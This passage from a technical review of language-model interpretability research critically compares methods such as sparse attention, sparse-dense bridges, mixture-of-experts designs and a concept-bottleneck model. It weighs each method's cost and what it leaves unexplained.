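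In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Activation patching also suggested that models generally use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer. Ordinary language models may therefore adjust how many layers they use a little. The effect was clearer after researchers fine-tuned models on the stories, especially when the training wasn't designed to preserve their general language ability.

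Curth and colleagues also found that the last layers can turn a right answer into a wrong one. On the longest stories, the logit lens gave the right answer up to half of the time in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but the model's final output was right only 10 per cent of the time. They think this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, challenge the inference from similar layers to unused layers. They measure how similar the residual stream is at different layers and combine the results into one number:

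$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} S_{ij}}$$

Here L is the number of layers and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between layers i and j, which is 1 when i = j. The result is 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs. It is 1 if all the layers are the same and L if they have nothing in common. For models with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30, which seems to suggest that the models use only one or two layers.

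But the residual stream keeps everything that earlier layers have added. The streams after 39 and 40 layers share 39 contributions, so they would be very similar even if every layer did something completely different. Gahtan and colleagues prove that, in this ideal case, the result is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is about 1.95 for 40 layers and never reaches 2. Fifteen of the 16 models they tested were below this value, most of them by 20 to 44 per cent, largely because different layers make related changes. A series of small, related changes could still be an important computation. This argument doesn't undermine the layer-skipping results of Csordás and colleagues, which measured what happens when a layer is missing.

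### One unit, one model or one behaviour

Whether a larger network is harder to read depends on how much of it someone wants to read. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern Dravid and colleagues found, with an exponent of 0.6.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Recurring neurons | 200, of which 60% have a clear meaning | 800, of which 80% do |
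| Other neurons | 800, of which 30% have a clear meaning | 9,200, of which 20% do |
| Neurons with a clear meaning | 360 (36%) | 2,480 (25%) |
| Neurons without one | 640 | 7,520 |

The large network has almost seven times as many clear neurons, and its recurring neurons are clearer than those in the small network. But a smaller share of its neurons are clear, and someone who wants to understand the whole network has almost 12 times as many unclear neurons to explain. If the percentages were slightly different, the average neuron would be equally clear in both networks, which is roughly what Zimmermann and colleagues found for image models.

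A single behaviour could be easier or harder to explain in a larger network. The explanation may be shorter if the larger network handles JavaScript with one selective neuron where a smaller one uses many mixed neurons, but it may have more steps if the larger network spreads the same calculation over 48 layers instead of 28. To find out, researchers would need to compare equally faithful circuits for the same task in networks that differ only in width or only in depth, which none of these studies did. Gao and colleagues found that wider weight-sparse models had smaller circuits, but they held the number of connections fixed, whereas widening an ordinary network adds connections as well as units.

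## Can a capable model be made more readable without losing capability?

Making a network larger doesn't reliably make it easier to read, and training one with few nonzero weights takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of similar ability. Researchers have therefore tried changes that require less computation. Some make another part of the model sparse, and others add a part that people can read, but nearly all leave most of the weights dense.

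### Closing most of the connections between tokens

In an ordinary transformer, an attention head draws at least slightly on every token it can see, because the softmax function that divides up its attention never gives exactly zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models so that most of these connections close completely. They added a gate, g, to each connection. The output at token i is then

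$$\sum_j g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(g_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

where a is the usual share of attention, v is the value at token j, and σ turns the match between query and key into a probability. Nothing else in the architecture changes, so the method can start from a finished model's weights. Training then solves a constrained problem:

$$\text{minimise the expected number of open gates} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

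Training puts more weight on predicting text when the loss is above the target τ, and more on closing gates when the loss is below it. Unlike an ordinary penalty on connections, this method doesn't require guessing the right strength in advance.

GPT-2 ended with 0.22 per cent of its attention connections open, and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo with 0.44 per cent. Draye and colleagues say the models kept their original loss, which is slightly generous, because they set the target loss at 3.50 for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo, which started at 2.25. OLMo's increase raises its perplexity by about 4 per cent. The researchers also compared the sparse models with the originals rather than with dense models given the same extra training, which might have improved the dense models too. They did train both versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model in a preliminary test,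 where the sparse model scored 91.9 per cent at finding a fact in a long text and the dense one 91.8 per cent.

The percentages make the change look larger than it is. A dense model counts as using all of its connections even if most of them carry almost nothing. A closed connection can still have an effect, because its token remains in the softmax total. If a head has one open token and one closed token with equal scores, it copies only half of the open token's value, but it would copy all of it without the closed token.

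To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked components by the effect of patching each one alone, then kept as many of the top-ranked ones as they needed to account for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the circuit had nine heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. Across a wider set of tasks, including the one with Mary and John, the sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections but only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The number of heads is the fairer comparison because counting connections favours the sparse model, as it does with weight-sparse models. For each model, Draye and colleagues reported whichever replacement value, zero or the average, gave the smaller circuits. Drori's experience suggests that this can favour less faithful circuits.

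Sparse attention also makes it easier to see how information moves between tokens. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced how features for "large" raised the score of "small". Five attention heads accounted for 80 per cent of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 heads in the original. Closed connections need no analysis, so the time to compute each graph tracing such effects fell from several hours to several minutes.

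The weights remain dense. We can see that a head copied something from token 5 to token 8, but whether it does so still depends on dense query and key matrices, and each MLP is as hard to read as before. Retraining also did more than remove unimportant connections from GPT-2, since only about 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same before and after. An explanation of the sparse model may therefore be wrong about the original. That matters less if developers deploy the sparse model itself, which seems realistic because retraining OLMo took only 14 days on one graphics processor.

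### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to explain an existing dense model without changing it. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention step and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's internal state into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts it back.

Besides ordinary text prediction, the training has three aims:

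1. Each bridge should reproduce one model's internal state from the other's.
2. If a run starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse one, it should give the dense model's predictions.
3. A run that crosses in the other direction should do so too.

Two four-layer models have eight steps each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model performs each step. Gao and colleagues trained only on runs that switch between the models once, to approximate training on all 256.

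They tested the bridges by editing a readable channel in the sparse model and transferring the edit to the dense one. Suppose a channel's value is a on the real prompt and a′ on a prompt with the opposite property. The edit to the dense model's state is

$$s\,(a' - a)\,b$$

where b is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, after a correction for scale, and s is a strength between 0 and 1.

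The first experiment used the channel that records which type of quotation mark opened a string. The prompt had a double mark. When Gao and colleagues changed the channel to its value for a single mark, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second experiment, the model had to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". The chosen channel was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with words such as "if" and "while". Moving it towards its "while True" value made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. Gao and colleagues describe this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

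The evidence is only preliminary, because it consists of two successes, one of them partial, on channels that researchers picked by hand. These results show that the bridge found directions that influence the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes its answer in the same steps as the sparse one. Two models can pass through matching states and still do different things between them. Training on mixed runs makes a close match more likely, but the models could still compute differently within each step.

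Bridges also require the compute for sparse training, since the sparse partner has to be trained. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing that compute by training the partner only on a narrow set of texts that matter for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would explain less of the model, and the explanation might not hold on other texts.

### Do experts have clearer neurons?

Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because developers already use them at large scale for efficiency. Their weights are dense, but only a few experts run on each token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested whether this reduces superposition, using a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. In one comparison, every network had 20 dimensions for storing 100 features, with the dimensions either in a single block or divided among 4, 10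 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts held fewer features per dimension.

This is partly a matter of geometry, because features in different experts can't interfere with each other. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a network with no superposition, which has one expert for every possible combination of active features. But with 100 features and five active at once, it would need about 75 million experts.

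They conclude that experts may bring interpretability "without sacrificing performance", but in the comparison with 100 features, the dense network had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity they tried. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The comparison somewhat favors the dense network, since all the networks had the same total size but only the dense one used all of it on every input.

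In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 real language models, including Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. They trained probes to detect each concept from just a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the concept closely. The probes worked better on experts than on dense MLPs, especially with a single neuron, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, so the total number of parameters doesn't seem to explain the result.

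Some of the advantage may come from how the models were tested. Herbst and colleagues compared the best layer of each dense model with the best expert from any layer of each mixture. A mixture with 64 experts in each of 16 layers offers 1,024 candidates, compared with 32 for a dense model with 32 layers. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. This makes sense for studying what a neuron means when its expert is running, but the router has already done part of the sorting. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens show the concept and the examples aren't rebalanced, a probe that always answers yes gets an F1 score of about 0.95 out of 1 without using any neuron's activation.

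Herbst and colleagues also suggest describing whole experts instead of neurons. They used language models to label hundreds of experts and found that many performed narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. These labels describe each expert's function, but the weights inside the experts and the attention layers are still dense.

### Giving each expert its own output

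In a standard mixture of experts, even an expert whose neurons are easy to interpret writes its output to the same residual channels as every other expert. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prevented this by letting each expert write to only one channel. Each layer of their language model has 768 small experts that read the full residual stream, and a router picks 38 of them for each token. They trained this model, a dense model and a standard mixture of experts on ten billion tokens, with roughly the same computation per token.

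The readability score uses descriptions that a language model wrote for each channel of a layer's output, based on passages where the channel's value was high. The score is higher if a channel's description fits new passages for that channel better than another channel's description does.

| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Readability of output channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
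| Standard experts | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| One output channel per expert | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

Whether the new design loses capability depends on which model it is compared with. It predicts text slightly better than the dense model and is much easier to read, though it stores more than twice as many parameters. It predicts text much less well than standard experts, with a perplexity about 22 per cent higher, so developers of large models would probably choose the standard design.

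The low score for standard experts doesn't contradict the findings of Herbst and colleagues, who measured neurons inside each expert. Mankash and colleagues measured the sum of the experts' contributions, which can be hard to interpret even when the individual neurons are easy to interpret.

The new design also limits each layer to 38 nonzero outputs out of 768 per token, so some of the gain could come from activation sparsity rather than from separating the experts. Korznikov and colleagues got clearer neurons just by limiting how many could be active. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's output scored 0.489, close to the score of the new design's own channels, so tools applied after training could recover most of the benefit without a new architecture.

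Readable channels made some interventions easier. Mankash and colleagues used 15 channels to detect hazardous requests and added a fixed pattern to seven channels to trigger a refusal. The next word began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and nine of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure on the dense model triggered only two refusals. However, this test gives the new design an advantage, because a dense model is unlikely to represent refusal in single channels. A method that looked for a direction across all of the dense model's channels might have done better.

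### Making the last step readable

Another approach is to make only the last layer sparse. In 2021, Wong, Santurkar and Madry trained the last layer of deep networks to have few nonzero weights, leaving the earlier layers dense. Suppose a classifier has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. A dense last layer has about two million weights, but if each class may use only 20 features, 20,000 remain. Someone can then list the 20 features that determine any class's score. The list is useful only if those features have clear meanings, and it doesn't show how the network computed them.

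*Sparse CLIP* (2026) makes the features themselves sparse while training a model to match images with captions. This produced interpretable features without reducing performance, whereas adding sparse autoencoders after training often lowers accuracy. The result still needs to be confirmed in other kinds of model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a readable last step into a much larger model. Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and writes by filling in masked tokens, a block at a time. Between the transformer and the final output layer, it has a concept module that divides the transformer's final vector, h, into three parts:

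$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, û, is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and the third, ε, is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each word's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

To teach the module its named concepts, Madsen and colleagues built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of text. One extra loss trains the module to predict those labels, and another discourages the named and unnamed parts from carrying the same information.

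### Does the concept module improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module over a roughly thousandfold range of computation, using both their own design and ordinary models that predict the next token. They found that the module's harm to text prediction didn't grow with scale, and that all four of their interpretability measures improved.

The first finding is plausible, but the trend looks stronger than it is. The list of concepts has the same length in every model, so the module takes up about 89 per cent of a model with ten million parameters but 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, this handicaps the smallest models and makes the loss seem to fall faster with scale than it does.

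Madsen and colleagues measure separation by the amount of linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts, where lower is better. In the smaller models, separation improved mainly with the number of parameters. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 they predicted from the trend with total computation. But it was worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second formula, which treated parameters and training tokens separately and fitted the small models better. In the final third of Steerling's main training run, the measure rose sharply to about 2.7, which they attribute to two changes in the training schedule. Larger models may separate the two parts better, but they don't do so automatically.

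The other measures also need careful interpretation. One is the share of each prediction that comes from the concept module instead of the remainder. Steerling's share was 0.876, but this includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones. If the named concepts contribute 2 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the share is 7/8, or 0.875, even though named concepts provide only a quarter of the total. The unnamed concepts also may not be distinct from one another. To save parameters, the developers restricted these concepts' roughly 100,000 directions to a 256-dimensional space, so many of them must overlap, which is the superposition that this part of the model was meant to avoid.

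Steerling's loss of 0.002 for predicting the right concepts doesn't show that its predictions were almost perfect, because most concepts are absent from most passages. If each passage had ten of 33,000 concepts, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,000 would have a loss of about 0.003.

For the last measure, a language model rated how well each concept's name matches the words the concept promotes, and Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5. This is perhaps the most encouraging result, because training did not directly reward this match. In a small study, human raters scored the labels 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for labels that people had written.

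Being able to read a concept doesn't guarantee control over it. Near the end of the main training run, the developers added a concept's direction to the model's internal state. This put more of the concept into the text than asking for it in the prompt did, scoring 1.07 out of 2 compared with 0.91. But the writing was worse, scoring 0.97 compared with 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The developers attributed these problems to the lack of such interventions during training, and added some in a later stage.

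They also found that removing the unexplained remainder, ε, which would force every prediction through the concepts, made the model enough worse that they kept ε. Steerling scores within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, which is a good result for an unusual design. But those models also differ in architecture, data and length of training, so the comparison can't show how much the module reduced performance at this size.

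Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling, develops interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they scale. A more basic limit is that all four measures concern only the module. When the module shows that "France" and "capital cities" raised the score of "Paris", it explains only the last step. The transformer layers below it are as dense as in any other model, and we don't know how they detected those concepts, or whether they found the answer another way and expressed it through them.

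### What each approach costs

| Approach | What becomes sparse | Main cost | Largest model tested | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Connections between tokens | 14 days on one processor and a slightly higher loss | 7 billion parameters | The MLPs, and why each gate opens |
| Bridges | The weights of a second model | Training that second model | Four layers | Whether the dense model takes the same steps |
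| Sparse last layer | The last layer's weights | Training one layer | Deep classifiers of 2021 | How the network computes its features |
| Standard experts | The experts in use | None, if developers would use them anyway | Tens of billions of parameters | The weights inside each expert, and attention |
| One output channel per expert | Each layer's output | A higher loss than standard experts | 274 million parameters | Attention, and how later layers mix the channels |
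| Concept module | The concepts behind each prediction | Labelling a trillion tokens and training a new model | 8 billion parameters | Everything before the last step |

Several of these methods act on different parts of a transformer, so developers could combine them. Draye and colleagues suggest adding sparse experts or sparse weights to sparse attention, which would extend sparsity to the MLPs, which their method doesn't change. Gao and colleagues are interested in experts with sparse weights, partly because a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token might stay readable with more nonzero weights in total. Each restriction might reduce capability a little, and the losses could add up. But the losses might also overlap, so that a model with sparse attention loses little more when its MLPs become sparse too.
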